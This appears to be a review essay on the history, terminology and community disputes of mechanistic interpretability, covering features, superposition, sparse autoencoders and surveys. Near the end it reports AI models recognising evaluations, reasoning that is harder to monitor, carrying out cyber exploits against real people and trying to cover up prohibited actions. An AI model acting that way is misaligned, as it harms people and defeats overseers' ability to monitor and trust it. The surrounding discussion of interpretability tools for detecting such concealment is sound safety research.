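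Community members sometimes classify studies in ways that match neither technical definition. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024), he described steering vectors as "more model internals work than mech interp", although steering a model is a causal intervention.

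Nanda (2025) acknowledged in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* that the field has no consensus definition. When a reader asked whether "mechanistic" work had to be causal, Nanda answered that the meaning had drifted, and that using a model's internals and being rigorous were separate matters. The bridge probe uses internals, so on this view the remaining question is how carefully the researcher tested it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda described becoming "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works.

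### Two communities

Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020, in the *Distill* articles on InceptionV1, to distinguish that work from *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's decision. Many of Olah's colleagues at Google distrusted saliency maps, and a senior one had said that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah hoped a new name would persuade such people to reconsider interpretability. The distinction has since faded, because mechanistic researchers now use related gradient methods to estimate which components matter.

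The approach was new in computer vision. But in 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, moved to language models, which NLP researchers had been interpreting since about 2016. Those researchers were already training probes, looking for meaningful neurons and sometimes checking their findings with causal interventions. They had held their first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had added an interpretability track to its main conference in 2020.

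The newcomers differed more in their habits than in their methods. Many joined from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they feared that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs and forums, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invite-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing at all because the findings might help others build more dangerous systems. The language model readings in popular guides to the field started with work from 2021 or 2022, so beginners who relied on them would miss about five years of earlier NLP research.

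Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, and the history they wrote reflects its grievances. But they discussed the paper with Nanda and Olah, and a later survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), describes a similar clash. Saphra and Wiegreffe think NLP researchers have increasingly embraced the word "mechanistic", partly because it attracts students and grants, while the survey reports that academics have not broadly adopted it.

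*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that academic laboratories are doing more of this research, but still describes the field as deeply associated with Anthropic, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The two communities also share more topics than before. The *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) include a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT.

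### Earlier work under other names

NLP researchers complained publicly that the newer community ignored their work. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on controlling language models through their representations, but said it failed to engage with about five years of research on the same topics. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". A few posts on social media can't show how common the problem was, but some cases are easy to check.

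Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching to a paper from that year, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda lists five names for the technique: activation patching, causal mediation analysis, interchange interventions, causal tracing and resample ablations. Someone who searches for one of these could easily miss the papers that use another.

A critical post on the Alignment Forum makes a similar case about polysemanticity. Since at least 2012, machine-learning researchers had been studying *entanglement*, in which a network mixes separate factors of the data. According to the post, *Zoom In* mentioned that literature in 2020 without citing any of it, and the new vocabulary may have kept apart two groups working on the same problem. The complaint is fair for polysemanticity, which is close to entanglement. Superposition is more specific, because it requires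 more features than dimensions, but the post also cites a precedent for it in a 1989 paper on "distributed coding".

Old disputes have also returned. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that probes could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and had begun to demand better baselines. Years later, researchers found a similar problem when sparse autoencoders produced easily described latents from transformers with random weights.

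Members of the newer community have answered these complaints in several ways. In a 2024 list, Nanda openly sets aside the academic norm of citing whoever introduced an idea, because the list is meant to bring people up to date quickly. In a 2025 guide, Nanda tells beginners to start doing research within a month rather than spend months reading papers first. On the Alignment Forum, one commenter replied to the critical post that reframing and reinventing ideas can be valuable in itself, and another thought "reinventing" was too strong a word for some of the post's examples. Other commenters agreed with the critic.

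These answers are reasonable for a reading list or a first project but less convincing for a research paper, because someone who doesn't know how random embeddings misled earlier researchers is more likely to leave out the same control. Nanda has also tried to reach academics directly by rewriting the modular addition study to suit their interests and language and submitting it for peer review.

### A definition with four conditions

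Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a technical definition that ignores who did the work. An explanation of a neural network counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | What the explanation must do | What the condition excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Explain the network itself, which turns text into probabilities for the next token | Explaining a chatbot's answer from the reasoning it writes out |
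| Ontic | Refer to things that really exist in the network | A useful fiction that helps people predict behaviour |
| Causal-mechanistic | Trace how the input produces the output, step by step | A correlation, a general law or a statement of purpose |
| Falsifiable | Make a claim that some experiment could show to be wrong | "Networks represent features as directions", if any direction counts as a feature |

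The bridge probe fails the third condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also borrow three tests for whether an activation represents something. A probe must be able to read the information from the activation, removing the information must make the model worse at its task, and patching it into another input must be able to mislead the model. For example, inserting the bridge's activation into a sentence about the Eiffel Tower should make the model more likely to treat the tower as the bridge. Probing without an intervention can satisfy only the first test.

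The third condition might exclude much more than probes, because it allows no unexplained gaps in the causal chain. Attribution graphs contain error nodes that nobody can interpret, and the indirect-object circuit reproduces only part of the model's score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *explanatory faithfulness* more leniently, as a matter of degree. It measures how closely an explanation's steps match the network's activations at each layer, whereas ordinary faithfulness compares only the outputs.

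The ontic condition assumes that the network contains an explanation for researchers to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the *ur-explanation* and believe there is only one, but the footnote meant to cite their argument has two question marks in place of the reference. Readers need that argument because Méloux and colleagues found that even a tiny network can have several equally good explanations.

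Practitioners show no sign of adopting this definition. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a 2026 ICML event, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno describe the field as the study of how neural networks function, which is broad enough to include the bridge probe. They also plan a debate between "ambitious" and "pragmatic" approaches, a split that makes a strict definition harder to agree on. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) defined the field by the ambitious aim of specifying a network's whole computation, perhaps as pseudocode. Pragmatic researchers mainly want interventions that work in particular cases, so they have little reason to care that a probe falls outside the definition if it reliably detects harmful requests.

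### What philosophers could add

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define the field more loosely, as work that explains a model's behaviour by finding the underlying causal mechanisms, mainly for researchers rather than the public. They exclude work that relies only on correlations between inputs and outputs, but include older NLP and computer-vision research, whatever its authors called it. They also defend behavioural experiments as evidence about mechanisms, since a model's mistakes in unusual cases can reveal which algorithm it uses.

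Their most useful suggestion concerns the word "feature". Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal thing that carries information, from its *content*, what the information is about. The bridge direction is a vehicle whose content is the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers use "feature" for both, so they can easily shift from asking what a model represents to asking how the model represents it.

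This distinction would prevent some misunderstandings, although Elhage and colleagues had already drawn a similar one in 2022 between a property of the input and the direction that represents it. In the case of the red and blue eggs and cubes, researchers would still have to decide whether the layer has two vehicles, one for colour and one for shape, or four, one for each kind of object.

Williams and colleagues think there may be no single correct way to divide a neural network into parts. Sharkey and colleagues had written of "carving neural networks at their joints", which suggests that each network has one natural set of parts. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one level as the true one, and that the best way to divide a network depends on what researchers want to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation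 depends on its user's concepts and goals, but they believe there is one underlying computation to explain.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook likewise urge AI researchers to copy the life sciences' coordinated strategies for working out how a whole system is organised. Interpretability researchers have been fairly receptive to philosophy. Smith's main argument against the strong feature hypothesis came from Dennett, Olah recommended Lakatos, and Geiger's work on causal abstraction draws on philosophical theories of causation. But these researchers mostly borrowed particular ideas, whereas Williams and colleagues want philosophers as continuing partners.

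### Who can take part

Each channel has some barrier to entry:

| Channel | Who can contribute | Documented barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Circuits Thread | Anthropic's team and selected commenters | The team decides which comments to print |
| Alignment Forum | Members, and others whose work they or the staff accept | One researcher applied for membership three times without success |
| LessWrong | Almost anyone | Moderators check a newcomer's first post and first comment |
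| Some early mechanistic workshops | Invited researchers | Attendance was by invitation |
| ACL conferences | Anyone who submits a paper | Rules on preprints discouraged some researchers until 2024 |
| arXiv's computer science section | Researchers with suitable papers | Position papers must pass peer review elsewhere first |

Invite-only workshops kept out NLP researchers, while ACL's rules on preprints discouraged mechanistic researchers, who were used to posting results immediately. Nanda conceded that the mechanistic community's growing interest in peer review had not extended to specialised NLP venues. arXiv's newer rule is likely to affect philosophers most, because they often write position papers, as Williams and colleagues did. Kästner and Crook's paper is on PhilSci-Archive, a philosophy of science repository that few interpretability researchers are likely to check regularly.

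Other claims about exclusion are closer to conjecture. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many didn't know the discussions existed. This is plausible, but they did not survey either group. They have better evidence that charities linked to effective altruism have given millions in grants for mechanistic research. They infer, reasonably, that the money led NLP researchers to adopt the label.

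It is also hard to tell how much newcomers depend on personal connections. Since 2021, the mentoring programme MATS has been a key way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Nanda advises beginners to make finding a mentor a major priority, and people who can't find one are probably at a disadvantage. But he also considers the field unusually easy to learn alone, because it has plenty of teaching material and many experiments need little computing power. The community is also no longer small. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that more than 600 people attended the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS in 2025.

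## Effects on cumulative progress

Research is cumulative when people can use an earlier result without having followed the argument behind it. Interpretability depends on this more as the field grows, because many newcomers learn what a feature is from an article or survey and may never see the forum thread or footnote that revised the definition.

### From a toy model to a working tool

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest example of one result leading to another. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the toy model of superposition. For that model, Elhage and colleagues borrowed ideas from compressed sensing, the branch of applied mathematics concerned with recovering a long list of mostly zero numbers from a few measurements. The same mathematics suggested that if a network's activations are sums of a few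 overlapping directions, dictionary learning could search for those directions. A sparse autoencoder is one dictionary learning method.

Researchers then found that a few autoencoder directions described activations more efficiently than principal components or random controls with the same variances and correlations did. They also found that people and language models could describe what many of the directions responded to.

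The toy model was easy to share because it consists of two short equations and its users choose the features themselves. Later researchers could change one part of the setup and compare their results with the original because the rest stayed much the same.

Greenspan and colleagues say that autoencoders came into mainstream use less than a year after the toy model. That was quick, but their estimate is slightly too low. The toy-model article came out in September 2022, and one of the two works they cite for the practical tool, a preprint by Cunningham and colleagues, appeared in September 2023.

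They have a reason, though, to present the first case as a method others can copy. They want to repeat the process with *renormalisation*, which physicists use to describe a system at coarser and coarser scales, and they propose a new toy model and a new tool for this. Autoencoders might also have arrived without the toy model, since *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces them to research on sparse coding from 1996 onwards.

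Autoencoders also inherited the main assumption of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, that features are directions, and they search only for directions. But the meaning of "feature" changed, from a part of the input that the researchers chose in the toy model to a direction that helps rebuild activations in an autoencoder. Greenspan and colleagues complain that AI safety researchers use the word inconsistently, but their own summary defines the toy model's features first as vectors in the input space and a paragraph later as directions in activation space.

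The change matters because researchers can check whether a toy network has represented a feature they chose, but nobody has a list of a language model's features to check an autoencoder against.

Researchers have built on some smaller tools just as quickly. In 2026 Anthropic's team introduced the J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation by averaging many measurements of how small changes at that point carry through the network. A post on LessWrong then proposed the R-lens, which takes the measurements differently. In October Anthropic described a third version in its informal notes, the J++ lens, which adopted the R-lens's improvement. Kola Ayonrinde led the project, which also sorted activations into clusters, fitted a separate lens to each and learned how to weight them, mostly by discarding the clusters that gave poor results.

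The J++ lens has the same form as the original J-lens, so anyone using the original can switch to it. In the researchers' tests, it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. Researchers could compare all three versions on the same tests without agreeing on what a concept is.

### A shared agenda

Sharkey and colleagues tried to coordinate the field more directly with *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which they posted in January 2025. Some of its 29 authors had taken opposite sides in earlier disputes. Nanda and Geiger had disagreed about the patching illusion. Bushnaq had criticised how researchers scored autoencoders, and Joshua Batson had helped write one of Anthropic's main articles about autoencoders.

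The introduction defines understanding how a network makes decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. People with different vocabularies can then compete by predicting what a network will do with an input that none of them has tried, and running the network to check.

Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that much remains unsettled. They note that researchers use "mechanistic" inconsistently, and say they use it to mean work on the mechanisms that let a network generalise. One of their sections is titled "Current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations". According to a note at the front, Apollo Research combined the contributors' perspectives on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, and the text does not necessarily reflect the views of any one author. The 29 names are therefore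 good evidence that rivals accept the same list of problems, but weak evidence that they accept the same terms. The journal version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025, eight months after the preprint.

### Which corrections reach the surveys

Newcomers often start with a survey, so surveys are a good place to see which corrections have spread. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, and Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain the main terms as follows:

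| Term | Bereska and Gavves | Naseem |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | A unit that nobody can split into simpler independent factors, or one that would get its own neuron if neurons were unlimited | A direction that corresponds to an interpretable concept |
| Superposition | More features than neurons, in overlapping combinations of neurons | The same, though a later passage has "dimensions" instead of "neurons" |
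| Polysemantic | A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts | A feature spread over several neurons, and later a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts |

Bereska and Gavves first posted their survey in April 2024 but must have revised it to include new results, because it discusses the circular representations of days and months that Engels and colleagues reported in May. They also report the correction to the Othello result. But they call the circles "non-linear", a description that Olah disputed in a July 2024 note.

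One paper presents the claim that features are directions as a hypothesis, with evidence for and against it, but then treats it as a definition, beginning the next section with "Having defined features as directions in activation space". Under that definition, a circular representation isn't a feature, so it can't count as evidence against the hypothesis.

If the linear representation hypothesis is true, the failure of a simple linear probe suggests that the network does not represent the feature. But in recurrent networks studied by Csordás and colleagues, linear probes failed on tokens that the networks had stored and could usually repeat. Someone who took the hypothesis as true by definition would wrongly conclude that the networks had not stored the tokens.

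Defining superposition by the number of neurons also causes problems. A model with fewer features than neurons is not in superposition under this definition, but it can still have more features than its residual stream has dimensions. Those features have to overlap in the residual stream, as Linsefors expects.

Naseem's survey is newer but less clear. It defines a feature as polysemantic if it is a combination of neurons. Most autoencoder latents would be polysemantic by this definition, but a table in the same survey credits autoencoders with discovering *monosemantic* features. Naseem also uses superposition as a metaphor for things competing for room, writing that incompatible human values can create "superposition-like conflicts" in a model that cannot represent every perspective at full strength. In the toy model, features share space easily when they are rarely active together, whether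 or not they are compatible.

In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues tried to make the vocabulary more precise. They define a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour for both. The causal test is an improvement because it rules out a neuron that responds to cars but has no effect on what the model does with them. But the formal definition requires only that the concepts are distinct, whereas researchers usually mean that they are unrelated. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dogs' heads facing either way could therefore count as polysemantic if left-facing and right-facing heads are separate concepts.

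Barez and colleagues also attribute polysemanticity to representational constraints and superposition. Bereska and Gavves were more careful in their survey two years earlier, listing superposition as one of three possible causes, along with features that do not line up with neurons and redundancy caused by noise during training.

Experimental criticism seems to have spread further than corrections to wording. Barez and colleagues warn that many autoencoder latents may be "non-causal or illusory", citing Leask and colleagues and the comparison with random networks. They also cite the papers on fragile faithfulness scores and on multiple valid circuits. Greenspan and colleagues cite the experiments on different seeds and on absorption, but they also cite the circle paper, under its revised title, as a sign that a model's structure may be nonlinear. Their 131 references do not include Olah's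 note, which explained why a circle can still be linear.

Criticism in forum comments may reach the fewest people. Bushnaq estimated in a comment how much performance autoencoders lose, and added that many people outside the field probably didn't realise it. One reason was that papers report prediction error on an ordinary scale, which hides that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Naseem's table of methods lists a trade-off between reconstruction and fidelity but doesn't indicate its size.

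Researchers cite forum posts in their papers, but the reference entries are sometimes flawed. Greenspan and colleagues cite Redwood's posts on causal scrubbing by web address, name only one author, and give an access date in January 2023, three years before their own paper. Someone probably copied the entry from an older list. If they had cited a numbered preprint, readers would know exactly which text they meant.

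Four works are a small sample, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A critical experiment usually gets its own paper, which later authors can cite as a limitation, while a better definition has to compete with a famous article that still contains the old one.

### Whether vague terms helped

The theorem in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, which Olah recommended, is about solids with flat faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The class in the book at first believes that this calculation gives 2 for every such solid. Then someone proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

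The students' replies have close parallels in interpretability. One student insists that the hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron, much as defenders of the linear representation hypothesis might insist that Hewitt's trained vectors aren't real features. Another redescribes a counterexample so that it fits Euler's formula. A star-shaped solid, for example, gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 if its faces are twelve five-pointed stars, but 32 − 90 + 60 = 2 if its faces are sixty triangles. Nanda similarly redescribed the Othello board, though an intervention also supported the new description.

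The book's most productive reply to a counterexample is to find the step of the proof that fails for it. The proof removes one face of a solid and stretches the rest flat. This works for a cube but not for a hollow cube, so the class limits the theorem to solids that can be stretched this way. Olah's revision is similar because it dropped only the part of the definition that the circles contradicted.

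Interpretability researchers have a harder task than Lakatos's students. The students can simply count a polyhedron's edges, but researchers must choose a definition and a tool before they can count a model's features. The students also have a proof to inspect, and they all hear every objection. Lakatos compressed more than a century of scattered mathematical work into one classroom conversation, and interpretability research is more like the original work than the conversation.

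The history of the word "gene" also supports leaving terms vague. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced it in 1909 and deliberately left open what genes were made of. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant worked out the order of several fruit-fly genes along a chromosome by counting offspring. If two traits that parents pass on together become separated in 1% of the offspring, their genes are one unit apart. Geneticists who disagreed about what a gene was could repeat the cross and get about the same distance. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer found that the units of function, mutation and recombination were different sizes and named each separately, but biologists also kept the broader word.

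Researchers have no comparable procedure for features in a language model, because an autoencoder trained from a different random seed produces a substantially different list of latents. The toy model came closer, because everyone who used it knew what the features were. Vagueness about the word "feature" did little harm at that stage and let researchers start before they had a definition. It became harmful when they used the word for whatever an autoencoder found in a real model.

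The comparison with genes also makes vague terms look better than they should, because genes turned out to exist. Chemists worked productively for decades with phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that they thought burning materials released.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

Two leading teams moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the goal that depended most on these terms, before the terms were settled. On December 1, 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had switched to *pragmatic* interpretability. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and chooses those where it has a comparative advantage. Nanda, Engels and their co-author Lewis Smith had all done much to clarify the field's vocabulary.

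Nanda explained the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). One influence was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is when the model recognizes that someone is testing it. The DeepMind team wanted more work like this, on tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that stand in for larger safety problems.

Anthropic made a similar change over the following year. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

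Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People also needed to find out why AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up prohibited actions.

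A team that wants to catch a model hiding a disallowed action needs a reliable internal warning signal. The team can test the signal on known cases, so it matters little whether the signal counts as a feature. A settled definition matters more for showing that a model has *no* dangerous mechanism. Barez and colleagues still list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. The two laboratories have postponed deciding what a complete list of a model's parts would contain.

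The new work also uses loose terms. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and puts the word in quotation marks. If two teams study the same incident and disagree about what the model was thinking, researchers will again have to decide what evidence would settle the disagreement.

### Proposed remedies

The easiest remedy is for authors to state which definition they use. Barez and colleagues go further and discuss what each method assumes about a model, which claims it supports and how strong those claims are. For example, an intervention that changes a behaviour supports a much weaker claim than a precise account of the mechanism behind that behaviour. This helps readers separate disagreements about evidence from disagreements about words.

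The same survey colours citations in its overview orange for formally published work and green for work without peer review. Peer-review status is useful to know but a poor guide to who is right, since the correction to the peer-reviewed Othello paper began as a web post.

Formal definitions also need numerical thresholds. Barez and colleagues require a polysemantic neuron's activations to be "large" for both concepts. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 for the *Titanic* and 3 for steam engines. The neuron is polysemantic if "large" means above 2, but not if it means above 5. Anthropic avoided this problem by stating its threshold for dead latents.

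Laboratories could also add corrections to the old articles themselves, as Anthropic did with its note on ghost grads. A line beside the definition of linearity in *Toy Models of Superposition* would probably reach more newcomers than Olah's note has.

Null models address a different mistake, which is treating artifacts of a tool as structure in the network. The tests on random networks exposed this problem in automated interpretability scores. But researchers can't use a null model to decide what to call a finding that passes the test.

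Shared benchmarks already help researchers compare ways of finding circuits. Greenspan and colleagues want more artificial data with a hierarchy that researchers know in advance, and Aryeh Brill, one of the team, has released code for generating it. In such data, "animal", "dog" and "greyhound" might be three levels, and researchers could check whether an autoencoder recovers all of them or merges some. Researchers would again know the right answer, which is the main advantage of a toy model. But the data would also share the toy model's weakness. Greenspan and colleagues warn that a toy model loses its value if its lessons don't hold in realistic settings.

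The most demanding proposal is *adversarial collaboration*, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted. In it, rivals design an experiment together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. Interpretability researchers came close to this in the exchanges over the Othello network and the patching illusion, but in both cases the cooperation began after one side had reached a conclusion.

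Agreeing on terms in advance would be especially useful for testing whether features combine by addition, because critics and defenders of the linear representation hypothesis could decide which vectors count as natural before anyone looked for examples. This would take time from both sides, and two of the teams best placed to do it have just committed to more urgent work.
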